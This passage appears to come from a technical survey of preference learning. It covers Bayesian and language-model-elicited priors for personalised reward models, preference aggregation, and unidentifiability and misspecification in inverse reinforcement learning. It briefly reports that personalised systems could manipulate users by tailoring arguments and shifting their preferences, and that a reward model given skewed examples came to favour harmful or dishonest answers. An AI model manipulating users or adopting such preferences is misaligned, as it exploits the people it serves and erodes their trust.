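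But the posterior mean lost to maximum likelihood, which has no prior and uses the weights that make the user's choices most probable. The posterior mean won 28%, 45% and 43% of the time, and it still won less than half the time after 500 comparisons. One possible reason is that the symmetric prior pulls each user's estimated weights towards an equal blend, whether or not users prefer that blend. A prior learned from other users would at least pull them towards common tastes. Another possible reason, which Shen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the best estimate of a user's weights may not produce the best blend of models.

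The posterior made the weights more stable when there were few comparisons. Its 90% intervals also contained the true values (the weights divided by the noise level) 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulated users in that test came from the same prior that the method assumed, and intervals based on the prior alone were about as wide and accurate. The comparisons had therefore added little information about these users.

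Hong and colleagues' method uses a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for an unknown probability, to represent uncertainty about the chance that one answer beats another. If the network could fit each training pair separately, the best Beta distribution would depend only on the number of examples in the prompt and on constants the researchers set. With their preferred setting, its mean would be 92% for one example and 99.4% for 16, whether or not the examples agreed. The distribution's width is therefore a doubtful measure of how informative the examples are.

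The method's strength is that it can change its standards without retraining. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, its accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, although an ordinary reward model scored 70.2% without any examples. Penalising departures from the uniform prior also helped. In one test, Hong and colleagues reversed some of the 32 examples and checked whether the model reversed the same share of its judgements. The two shares differed by an average of 25 percentage points without the penalty and 10 with it.

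### How many surveyed people is a prior worth?

A new service has no earlier users to learn φ from. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, get the prior from a language model instead, and compare it with a hierarchical Bayes prior fitted to real people. Their data concern travel and shopping rather than chatbots, but the comparison shows how much other people's choices add, which the four methods above leave open.

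Because utility coefficients have no natural units, Arcanjo and colleagues ask the language model for amounts of money wherever they can. Suppose it answers that a Swiss commuter would pay 30 francs to save an hour. If fares have a standard deviation of 50 francs and journey times have a standard deviation of 60 minutes, an extra standard deviation of time is as bad as an extra 30 francs, or 0.6 standard deviations of cost. The language model supplies only this exchange rate. The researchers assume that the coefficient for cost is −1, which fixes how reliably people choose the option with higher utility, so the coefficient for time is −0.6.

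These coefficients become the mean of a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 for each coefficient and no correlations between them. The method then uses Bayes' rule to update its distribution over the user's θ after every choice. Arcanjo and colleagues also prompted the language model to estimate its uncertainty, but they had to widen the resulting ranges about 16-fold before the method learned as quickly as it did with the fixed prior. They also tried prompting the model eight times and using the spread of the answers, but this failed too because the answers varied much less than people do.

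Arcanjo and colleagues used seven public datasets and set aside 100 people from each as new users. They fitted the hierarchical model to the remaining people, who numbered between 284 and 1,204 per dataset. Both priors also used personal details such as age and income. To express the language model's prior as an equivalent number of people surveyed, they refitted the hierarchical model to surveys of different sizes and found the size at which it overtook the language model. They did this for accuracy and log-loss, which reward models use in training and which heavily penalises confident mistakes.

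| Choices | Neutral prior | Language model's prior | Hierarchical prior | Worth in people (log-loss) | Worth in people (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss train, maglev or car | 25.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% | 10 | 6 |
| Trips in London | 21.6% | 61.9% | 78.3% | 18 | Under 6 |
| Cars, US | 33.6% | 52.3% | 64.1% | 7 | Under 2 |
| Cars, China | 36.3% | 43.6% | 50.1% | 6 | 3 |
| Electric or petrol car, US | 48.5% | 53.5% | 66.0% | 18 | Under 3 |
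| Beer | 35.1% | 48.2% | 54.0% | 38 | 65 |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 62.7% | 74.5% | 12 | 4 |

The percentages are accuracies before the user has made any choices. The language model's prior beat the neutral one on every dataset, but the gains in the first two rows look larger than they should because the neutral prior did worse there than random guessing, which would score 35% and 25%. The figure of 65 people for beer is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 19 to 432.

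Even these modest exchange rates may overstate the value of the language model's prior. On the Chinese car data, it had a slightly worse log-loss than the neutral prior, and it beat the hierarchical priors fitted to the smallest surveys only because they were badly overconfident. Arcanjo and colleagues used empirical Bayes, with a single estimate of φ from each survey. Averaging over the uncertainty in φ would probably have helped the small surveys most. The language model's training data may also have included published results from these datasets.

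The main language model, Qwen3-32B, is small by current standards, and a stronger one might do better. Arcanjo and colleagues also tried seven other small open models, and all but one had similar accuracy on the datasets where they were tried. The exception was an older model whose outputs included implausibly large sums of money.

A small survey can compete with the language model's prior because estimating a mean takes few people. If we knew each person's tastes exactly, the average over 25 people would have a standard error of a fifth of the standard deviation between people. Arcanjo and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping parts of the two priors. Before any of a person's choices were observed, giving the language model's prior the hierarchical model's variances and correlations changed its accuracy by at most 2 points, so most of the gap came from the mean. With 25 or more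 people, the survey's mean did at least as well as the language model's in log-loss on every dataset.

The variances and correlations matter once the user starts choosing. If people who dislike annual fees also tend to dislike high interest rates, one choice between credit cards is evidence about both. After 11 choices, the language model's prior reached 70.9% accuracy with its own variances and no correlations, and 77.5% with the hierarchical model's variances and correlations. The full hierarchical prior reached 77.9%. Surveying people therefore improves both the first guess about a new user and the learning from that user's choices.

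On most datasets, the language model's prior was worth data from about the same number of people, measured by log-loss, whether the prompt included personal details or described only the task. Personal details raised accuracy from 46.8% to 61.9% for trips in London, but lowered it from 65.9% to 62.7% for credit cards.

Arcanjo and colleagues also gave the language model the user's past choices and asked it to predict the next one directly. Direct prediction was never significantly better than updating an explicit prior, and was up to 18 points less accurate. Another method, AutoElicit, prompts a language model for means and standard deviations. It was less accurate than their method on three datasets and more accurate on one, the Swiss data, even though they had tuned their method on data from other people in that dataset.

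### What the population level does not decide

A prior fitted to a thousand people describes those people. If 80% of a chatbot's users want essay tips, then 80% is a good first guess at the probability that a new user from the same population wants them, but this doesn't mean the chatbot should give everyone essay tips. A majority vote between essay tips and grant information favours the tips, maximising average utility favours grant information, and a chatbot that can tell its users apart can give each group what it wants. The same φ is compatible with all three policies, and with any view about whether low-income students should count for more because they have more at stake.

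φ also depends on whom the developers ask. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, notes that most comparison data come from English-speaking, Western and educated people. Adding levels to the model won't correct this, because the other people's choices aren't in the data.

Gârbacea argues that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral, and cites Arrow's theorem. Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem doesn't apply directly to reward models, which use numbers instead of rankings. But one of Arrow's conditions is that a group's ranking of two options should depend only on how its members rank those two. The pooled model breaks this condition in the college example, where four extra answers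 moved grant information above essay tips.

The case for personalisation is that it can help minorities without making anyone else worse off. If 60% of people like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, one shared reward will favour directness, while a personalised model can satisfy both groups. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks. Lee and colleagues found a much smaller gain of 1.4 points on PRISM, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the task and the measure.

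A population prior also makes a model slower to learn what minorities want. Suppose a chatbot starts with a 20% probability that a new user wants grant information, and that people pick what they want 73% of the time. If the user picks grant information once, the probability rises to 40%. It passes half only after she picks it a second time, when it reaches 65%. A high-income student, by contrast, gets the right answer from the start.

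Critics object that people's preferences shift too much with mood and wording to learn from. Gârbacea replies that some, such as a preferred style of communication, are fairly stable, and that a model can treat others, such as how much detail someone wants, as depending on the situation. This seems right, but modeling that dependence requires more data from each person, and Lee and colleagues had fewer than ten comparisons from a typical PRISM user.

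Manipulation is a more serious worry. A system with information about someone's values and weaknesses can tailor its arguments to them, and may gradually change what she wants. If its model treats θ as fixed, the changes it causes would look like better estimates of her tastes. Gârbacea responds that imposing the majority's preferences on everybody is also a kind of manipulation. But a chatbot whose style someone dislikes is not exploiting her weaknesses, so the comparison does little to answer the objection. The proposed safeguards are more convincing. They would let users see, correct and delete what a system has inferred about them, and would require the system to keep showing them views they don't share.

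Others worry that nobody could audit a chatbot that behaves differently for each user. Gârbacea proposes personalising only within limits. Tone, length and technical level can vary freely, but value-laden topics need safeguards, and factual accuracy and protection from harm should be the same for everyone. This division is sensible, but it brings back the problem of aggregation, because people disagree about what counts as harm and someone has to set the limits. Gârbacea suggests open deliberation and decisions that people can contest, as in a legal system.

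Developers would also have to build in those limits. When Hong and colleagues gave their reward model examples that favoured the more harmful or dishonest answer, it learned to prefer such answers in up to 89% of new cases.

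## What behaviour cannot settle

If two hypotheses give every possible observation the same probability, the likelihood ratio between them is always 1, so no amount of data can move their odds away from the prior odds. A quantity is unidentifiable if the data can't distinguish between its possible values.

Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, gives a medical example. Researchers took blood from 787 people to estimate how common HIV was. Of the results, 699 were negative, 52 were positive and 36 were missing. These data can't show what share of the missing results would have been positive. An analyst who starts by thinking that every share is equally likely will still think so after a million tests. She knows that between 6.6% and 11.2% of the sample had HIV, but a larger sample won't narrow that range if the same fraction of results is missing.

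Behaviour leaves similar gaps in what an observer can learn about a person's rewards. Some gaps are harmless, and she can close others by watching the person in other situations. But if she doesn't know how the person turns wants into actions, she can't work out the rewards from behaviour alone.

### Units and empty rewards

The mildest ambiguity is the choice of zero and units, which is as arbitrary for rewards as for utilities. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) treats it as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. It is superficial for one person with a known reward function, but the units matter when averaging over several candidate reward functions, and when choices are noisy the units are confounded with β.

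Every action is optimal under a reward function that is zero everywhere, so no behaviour can rule that function out. A Bayesian observer can still often dismiss it as improbable, because the observer's choice model has to give each action a probability. If someone who values nothing chooses between apples and bananas at random, the chance of taking ten bananas in a row is 1 in 1,024. The hypothesis remains plausible only if a person who values nothing might still have a fixed habit of taking bananas.

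### Different rewards, same behaviour

In 2000, Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. List the reward for each place in a vector R. Let P_a contain the probabilities of moving between places under action a, P_π the probabilities under the person's own policy, and γ the discount factor. The policy is optimal exactly when

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

for every action a, where I is the identity matrix. In words, no single departure from what she does would bring her more total reward. Many reward functions usually pass this test.

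Amin and Singh describe someone who always takes the shortest route through a maze to a square x. She may care only about x, or she may also like a square y that lies on one of the shortest routes. An observer can find out by moving the walls. In one such maze, she goes to y when it is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, which shows that she likes y and gives some idea of how much.

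Amin and Singh prove that an observer who could build any environment she liked could learn an optimal agent's whole reward function, apart from its units. She first offers the agent direct choices between pairs of places until she has found the best and the worst. Then she compares every other place with gambles on those two, as in the traveller's lottery. Since one environment can test many places at once, about 20 environments would be enough to learn the rewards of 100 places to within 0.01, though few observers have that much control over anyone's surroundings.

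Other ambiguities are harder to spot. Suppose rewards lose 10% of their value with each step, and a colleague cares about fruit but not about the kitchen itself. An observer wrongly thinks she gains 0.9 on entering the kitchen, loses 0.1 for every step she stays and loses 1 on leaving. If she leaves at the next step, that loss is worth 0.9 when she enters, which cancels the gain. If she waits a step first, the two losses are worth 0.09 and 0.81 when she enters, which also add up to 0.9. The imagined rewards cancel however long she stays, so they never affect what she does.

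Ng and colleagues described this kind of change, called potential shaping, in 1999. It adds γΦ(next place) − Φ(current place) to the reward for each step, where Φ can be any function. In the example, Φ is 1 for the kitchen and 0 elsewhere.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) catalogue what different kinds of data cannot determine about a person's rewards, even in unlimited amounts. The table omits rewards for events that can't happen and for situations the person can never reach.

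| Data | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisily rational behaviour, with β known | Potential shaping, and redistribution among an action's possible results |
| Choices between lotteries over whole courses of action | The units, and potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting point |
| Noisy comparisons of stretches of behaviour of any length, with β known | Nothing |

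The last row depends on people making mistakes in exactly the way the formula describes, as Skalse and colleagues stress.

A vending machine that gives a banana or an apple with equal chance illustrates redistribution. A woman's choice to press the button depends only on the average reward, so she will behave the same way whether the banana and apple are worth 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 100 and −99. The difference doesn't matter for predicting whether she will press the button again. But if the owner refills the machine with bananas only, the three reward functions lead to very different predictions. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when an action's results change, behaviour in the old environment may put no limit on the action's reward in the new one.

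Watching her use the refilled machine would remove this ambiguity. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that a noisily rational agent's behaviour in two sufficiently different environments reveals its reward function up to a constant, as does its behaviour under two discount factors. If the colleague became so impatient that rewards lost half their value with each step, the imaginary feelings about the kitchen would no longer cancel. Entering and then leaving would bring her 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and she would visit just for that.

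Whether a new environment reveals potential shaping also depends on what earns the rewards. If the 0.9 comes from arriving in the kitchen, it cancels in every environment with the same discount factor. If it comes from pushing the kitchen door, the observer can lock the door and see whether the person keeps pushing, as someone who really gained 0.9 from each push would.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists have the same difficulty when they estimate preferences from sequences of choices. With 10 situations and 3 actions in each, they must find 30 rewards from only 20 independent probabilities. They often fill the gap by assuming they know the reward for one action in each situation. One study of people reading serial fiction, for example, set the reward for quitting to zero. If such an assumption is wrong, the model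 can still fit the behaviour perfectly and then fail when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust give the extreme example of a model that fits any behaviour because it sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it.

Recent work has extended these results without removing the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers continuous situations and actions and finds that behaviour in a fixed environment still cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping or in cases that never arise. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that earlier results assumed exponential discounting, so they don't apply to the woman who gives in to the doughnut shop.

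### Planners and rewards

All these results assume that the observer knows how the person turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her planner, the rule that turns any reward function into a policy. A pair is compatible with her policy π if p(R) = π.

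They also give the observer perfect knowledge of π, so she already knows what the person would do in every situation, including what the person would say if asked. Amin and Singh's experiments can't help her further, because π includes the person's behaviour in all of them.

By Theorem 1, for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The planner that returns π for every reward function proves this. The second part of the theorem is that any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function.

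Suppose a woman always takes a banana. Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs would explain this as follows.

| Planner | Reward function | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Bananas are good | She gets what she wants |
| Indifferent: follows π regardless of reward | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing and acts from habit |
| Greedy: picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
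| Anti-greedy: picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always does it |
| Anti-rational | Bananas are bad | She wants to avoid bananas and gets it exactly wrong |

The middle three rows are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs. They fit any policy, and none of them describes a person who makes occasional mistakes. The last row negates both the planner and the reward in the first. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. An assistant that believed the last row would keep bananas away from her.

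Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible damage as regret, the reward lost by not following the best policy. They use a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved for agents with corrupted reward signals. Under this bound, whatever policy an assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

Suppose an assistant must give the woman one of two fruits, each of which could be worth anything from −1 to 1. The worst mistake is to give her a fruit worth −1 instead of one worth 1, a regret of 2. Tossing a coin limits the worst expected regret to 1, and no other strategy can guarantee less. An assistant with good reasons to think the worst case improbable can expect to do much better, but those reasons must come from something other than her behaviour.

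### Why simplicity does not help

People usually answer such theorems by appealing to Occam's razor. A pair in which the agent hates everything it does seems contrived, so perhaps the observer should give simpler pairs higher prior probability. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of program length.

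They start from the fact that applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward function yields the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a program for the policy needs only a few more lines to become a degenerate pair, such as "ignore the reward and do this", so the degenerate pairs are among the simplest compatible ones. The sign-reversed pair is about as complex as the original, because it adds only two minus signs.

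This assumes a "reasonable" programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if turning any compatible pair of planner and reward function into a degenerate or sign-reversed one adds at most c bits to the shortest program, and they want c to be small. A language could fail this test by using the single symbol 0 for the true pair and millions of symbols for every other pair, but its designer would already need to know the true pair.

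They then argue, as a conjecture, that a pair matching our own judgements about people's mistakes is more complex than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to specify the size of every such bias. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, as studies of the Allais paradox show, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Any verdict on what counts as a mistake therefore contains information that isn't in the behaviour.

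This conjecture matters more than the formal part. If the shortest description of how people behave were a list of their values and planning habits, the reasonable pair would be about as simple as the degenerate ones and would have a comparable prior probability. If the reasonable pair takes 100 more bits to describe than a degenerate one, the prior odds against it are about 10³⁰ to 1.

The result for the sign-reversed pair is weaker than it may look, because pairs of "comparable" complexity can have very different probabilities. If reversing the signs adds ten bits to the description, the original pair is about 1,000 times more probable under the prior, which is enough for most purposes. But the reversed pair could equally have the advantage in a language where "minimise" is shorter than "maximise".

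Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. Penalising long running times doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, since it only has to run the policy. Limiting only the reward function's complexity allows a reward of zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity allows the greedy planner. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would still allow using one degenerate pair in half of all situations and another in the rest.

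### Ninety to ten

Suppose an observer gives a probability of 90% to "rational with reward R" and 10% to "anti-rational with reward −R". Both hypotheses give the same probability, L, to whatever the woman does. After any number of observations, the probability that she is rational is

0.9L/(0.9L + 0.1L) = 0.9.

Now add a level. Let s be the share of people who are rational, and suppose the observer thinks s is equally likely to be 85% or 95%. She watches a thousand people, each of whom is either rational with some reward function Rᵢ or anti-rational with −Rᵢ. If either hypothesis gives person i's behaviour the probability Lᵢ, then

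P(behaviour of person i | s) = sLᵢ + (1 − s)Lᵢ = Lᵢ.

The share s has dropped out. After a thousand people, s is still equally likely to be 85% or 95%, and the next person still has a 90% chance of being rational. In the office example, Ann's choice of a banana was evidence about Ben because banana people take bananas more often than apple people do. An added level passes evidence from one person to another, and here nobody's behaviour provides any. Adding more levels above s would make no difference, even if the system learned at every level, unless the system also got a different kind of evidence.

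An assistant can act on a 90 to 10 split between R and −R. If a banana is worth 1 under R and −1 under −R, giving her one has an expected utility of 0.8. But an assistant that started with a 10 to 90 split would withhold bananas forever, and nothing she did would correct it.

### Assumptions about what people want

The odds stayed fixed because the observer's prior gave each reward function the same probability as its negative. Suppose the observer still thinks that 90% of people are rational, but now believes that 95% of people dislike being burned, whether or not they are rational. A woman keeps her hand out of a flame. Either she is rational and dislikes burns, which had a prior probability of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, or she is anti-rational and likes them, which had a prior probability of 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The probability that she is rational rises from 90% to 99.4%.

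Her behaviour left the odds between those two explanations at 171 to 1 and only ruled out the other two combinations. An observer who believed that 5% of people dislike burns would conclude from the same behaviour that she was probably anti-rational, with only a 32% chance of being rational. With the added level, both observers would revise their estimates of s after watching a thousand people avoid flames, but in opposite directions.

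Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, find cases where a prior identifies a parameter that the data alone cannot. In Gustafson's HIV example, the data favour the assumption that results went missing at random by 3.7 to 1, although that assumption is known to be untestable. They favour it only because the prior for the alternative treated a missing rate of about half as the most likely, while under 5% of results were actually missing.

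Armstrong and Mindermann call beliefs of this kind normative assumptions. They include beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational, and nobody can derive them from observation alone. People often agree about who is behaving irrationally, so they must share many of these assumptions. A friend who calls the smoker addicted is relying on such an assumption. The assumptions come from human judgement, so a designer who uses them has to decide whose judgement to trust where people disagree.

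### Looking inside the head

Knowing how someone reaches a decision can help reveal their preferences when the decision alone doesn't. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a very strong hand, and calls his bet. She may want his money, or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and in this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites.

If she called because her brain estimated from the cards that she had a high chance of winning, she wanted the money. If she called because Bob's confident manner suggested that she would probably lose, she wanted Bob. The two algorithms lead to the same action but use different information. To identify which one she used, an observer must know which brain activity represents the chance of winning, and that also takes interpretation.

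Armstrong has also proposed building a utility function from a person's partial preferences. When someone imagines two situations that differ in one respect and judges one better, that judgement is a partial preference with some strength. A procedure combines these judgements into a utility function and uses the person's preferences about their own preferences to adjust the weights.

In a toy version, a robot sorts red cubes and blue eggs. It prefers a cube in the right bin to one in the wrong bin with a strength of 20. But it also prefers the right bin to the floor by 12 and the floor to the wrong bin by 12, which adds up to 24. The procedure resolves this inconsistency by setting the value of the right bin 10.46 above that of the floor and the value of the wrong bin 10.46 below it, a gap of about 20.9. For eggs, the preference for the right bin over the wrong one has a strength of 17, but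 the robot would also like to treat both objects alike, so the procedure moves the 20 down to 19 and the 17 up to 18.

Here the extra information comes from the person's own thoughts. This seems better than relying entirely on a designer's idea of rationality, and it gives the person some say in how to resolve her contradictions. But someone still has to decide which thoughts count as preferences and how to combine them. If the comparisons come from a survey, they are also behaviour, and the observer needs a planner that describes how people answer surveys. For example, people may use a rating scale inconsistently without realising it.

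### Tasks with known goals

Ghosal and colleagues estimated β using goals that the observer already knows, and such goals can also show whether someone is rational or anti-rational. An anti-rational woman who wants to win a chess game will try to lose. Suppose twenty people who all want to win play to win. The chance that s is 95% and not 85% then rises from 50% to 90%, and the chance that a new person is rational rises from 90% to 94%. The added level is useful again because it lets evidence about the twenty people inform the estimate for a new person.

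Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that the players wanted to win, then inferred what servers believed about their chances with each kind of serve.

The extra information is that the observer knows the person's goal, which is very plausible for a tennis professional. As with estimating β, the observer has to assume that people plan in the same way for other goals. Chess games alone could never rule out that a woman is rational at chess and anti-rational about fruit.

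### Learning the planner

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn planners from data. Their demonstrators were simulated agents on grids of 196 squares, seven of which carried rewards. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, over- or underconfident, or prone to temptation. They represented the planner with a neural network that could be adjusted to fit the demonstrators' behaviour.

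In one version, the network learned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In another, it was given no rewards. It first imitated an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. Shah and colleagues scored each method by the percentage of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner would earn using the inferred rewards. The table averages their results over six demonstrators without random noise and six with it.

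| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Learned planner, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% |
| Learned planner, no starting assumption | 3% | 3% |
| Network that assumes optimal planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-optimal planning | 96% | 48% |

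The result in the third row is expected from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The version without a starting assumption inferred rewards that were almost worthless. Yet when the demonstrator was optimal, it correctly predicted 72% of the demonstrator's actions on new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal. It would have looked like the better model if judged by its predictions alone.

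Shah and colleagues conclude that the errors from using a neural network as the planner far outweigh the benefit of learning biases. This held for demonstrators without noise, where an exact calculation with slightly wrong assumptions did best. With noise, the learned planners did far better than that calculation. All the demonstrators were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how well either approach would work on people.

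A bias can even help an observer infer someone's preferences, if the observer knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person stays away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which one it is.

The learned planners got their extra information either from known rewards or from the assumption that people are nearly optimal. The assumption is easier to use because it doesn't require knowing what anyone wants, but it is most likely to fail where a bias is strong and consistent, as the smoker's is.

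## When the model of the person is wrong

A woman wants to stop eating doughnuts, but she passes a doughnut shop on her way to work and gives in on seven mornings out of ten. An observer assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 and considers two hypotheses. If she wants doughnuts, buying one has a utility of 1 and walking past has 0. If she wants to avoid them, the utilities are reversed. As in the fruit example, each purchase multiplies the odds that she wants doughnuts by e, and each refusal divides them by e. After seven purchases and three refusals, the odds have gone from even to e⁴, or about 55 to 1, so the observer is 98% sure that she wants doughnuts.

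The observer's model is misspecified, because neither hypothesis describes how she chooses. More data only make the observer more confident. After 100 mornings and 70 doughnuts, the odds are e⁴⁰ to 1, or more than 10¹⁷ to 1.

### The best predictor can have the wrong values

With enough data, the posterior of a misspecified model normally settles on the hypothesis whose predictions are closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The woman buys a doughnut 70% of the time. "Wants doughnuts" predicts 73%, a divergence of 0.002, and "wants to avoid them" predicts 27%, a divergence of 0.402. The log odds in favor of "wants doughnuts" therefore grow by the difference, 0.4, on an average morning, whether or not she wants them.

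Testing the model's predictions would hardly help. The observer would need about 870 mornings before the gap between 70% and 73% reached two standard errors. If the observer then adjusted β to 0.85, they would predict her purchases perfectly but still be wrong about her values.

A hyperprior doesn't fix this. Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that 80% of people want doughnuts and that only 20% do, and then sees ten colleagues who all behave like this woman. The hyperprior extends the same mistake to people the observer hasn't seen yet, so the observer starts out about 80% sure that the next colleague wants doughnuts too.

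The observer needs a hypothesis that includes temptation, as Evans and colleagues' model does. Suppose this hypothesis has a prior of 5% and correctly predicts that the woman gives in 70% of the time at the shop. Away from the shop, she chooses what she wants 73% of the time. A colleague then offers on four evenings to bring her a snack the next day, and each time she asks for fruit instead of a doughnut.

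| Hypothesis | Prior | After ten mornings | After the four evenings too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants doughnuts | 47.5% | 88.8% | 12.7% |
| Wants to avoid them and isn't tempted | 47.5% | 1.6% | 12.7% |
| Wants to avoid them but is tempted | 5.0% | 9.6% | 74.6% |

With the morning data alone, adding the extra hypothesis changed the odds little, because "wants doughnuts" predicts the mornings almost as well. The evening data changed them much more, but without the extra hypothesis it would only have brought the odds back to even.

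A hyperprior is now useful. Suppose the share of tempted people is equally likely to be 5% or 50%, with everyone else split evenly between the other two hypotheses. After two colleagues with records like hers, the observer is 98% sure that the share is 50%. If a third colleague then has seven doughnuts in ten mornings and no evening record, the probability that he is tempted is 66%. The observer can use the hyperprior to learn how common temptation is, but only if temptation is already one of the hypotheses.

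### How much error does how much harm

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that, for an observer with unlimited data, assuming noisy rationality leads to the correct optimal policy only if the person's best action is also her most frequent one in every situation. If the woman gave in on four mornings in ten, the observer would infer a utility gap of 0.41 instead of 1, but in the right direction. If she gave in on seven, the observer would wrongly infer that she prefers giving in.

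Even an observer who identifies the best option may rank the others wrongly. Suppose a man likes a café best, then a sandwich, then a doughnut, but temptation leads him to choose the café 50% of the time, the sandwich 20% and the doughnut 30%. The observer correctly infers that he likes the café best, but an assistant using the inferred utilities will buy him a doughnut when the café is closed.

Skalse and Abate show that an observer who assumes noisy rationality is guaranteed to rank every policy correctly only if the person follows that model exactly, although the observer can be wrong about β. An observer who assumes perfectly optimal behaviour loses the guarantee if that assumption is wrong in any way. The result for β assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't contradict Ghosal and colleagues' finding that overestimating β does harm.

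Skalse and Abate also found that the observer must know the person's discount rate exactly to be sure of identifying the best policy. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a nearly correct rate does not guarantee nearly correct rewards, as they had earlier presumed it would. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means that they rank all policies the same way, 1 means that they rank them in opposite ways, and unrelated functions are about 0.5 apart. If the discount rate is wrong by any amount, however small, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one.

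Suppose a colleague discounts future rewards by 11% per step, but the observer assumes 10%. She visits the kitchen, has to leave one step later, and values the whole visit at 10. The observer could explain this with a reward of −1,790 for entering and 2,000 for leaving, because −1,790 + 0.9 × 2,000 = 10. At her real discount rate, these rewards add up to −1,790 + 0.89 × 2,000 = −10, so an assistant that used them would keep her out of the kitchen.

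Few observers would settle on huge rewards that nearly cancel, because most sensible priors make them very improbable. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of these failures, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward function.

Mistakes about the consequences of actions can do similar damage. In an example adapted from Skalse and Abate, a woman walks on a slippery floor. When she steps right, she is equally likely to go straight right or along either of the two rightward diagonals. She dislikes going straight right, which is worth −1 to her, but each diagonal is worth 2, so the step is worth 1 on average. An observer who thinks the floor is dry will conclude that she likes going straight right. Skalse and Abate also cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that mistakes about which options a person had can be catastrophic.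 For example, an observer who doesn't know that the salads have sold out may wrongly conclude that someone who buys a doughnut chose it over a salad.

Skalse and Abate's other negative result is that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred preferences. With β = 1, someone who prefers bananas by 0.01 takes them 50.25% of the time, and someone who prefers apples by 0.01 takes bananas 49.75% of the time. Ruling out very small rewards doesn't help, because a reward function can be large only in parts that cancel out. But their measure of distance between reward functions ignores the size of the rewards, so confusing these two people counts as the worst possible error, even though giving either person the wrong fruit lowers their reward by only 0.01.

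### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also prove that, in the worst case, a model with continuous actions can be as close as we like to a person's true behaviour and still lead to a very large error in θ. But they prove this with a contrived example, in which a person whose θ is below 0.001 becomes a billion times more likely to choose actions in a small interval around the one the observer happened to see.

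They rule out such cases by assuming that behaviour is strongly log-concave in θ. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes her switch to vanilla. A constant c measures how sharply the logarithm of each action's probability curves as θ changes. If θ* is the true value and θ̃ the inferred one, then

E[(θ̃ − θ*)²] ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is the average divergence between the person's true behaviour and the model's predictions at θ*.

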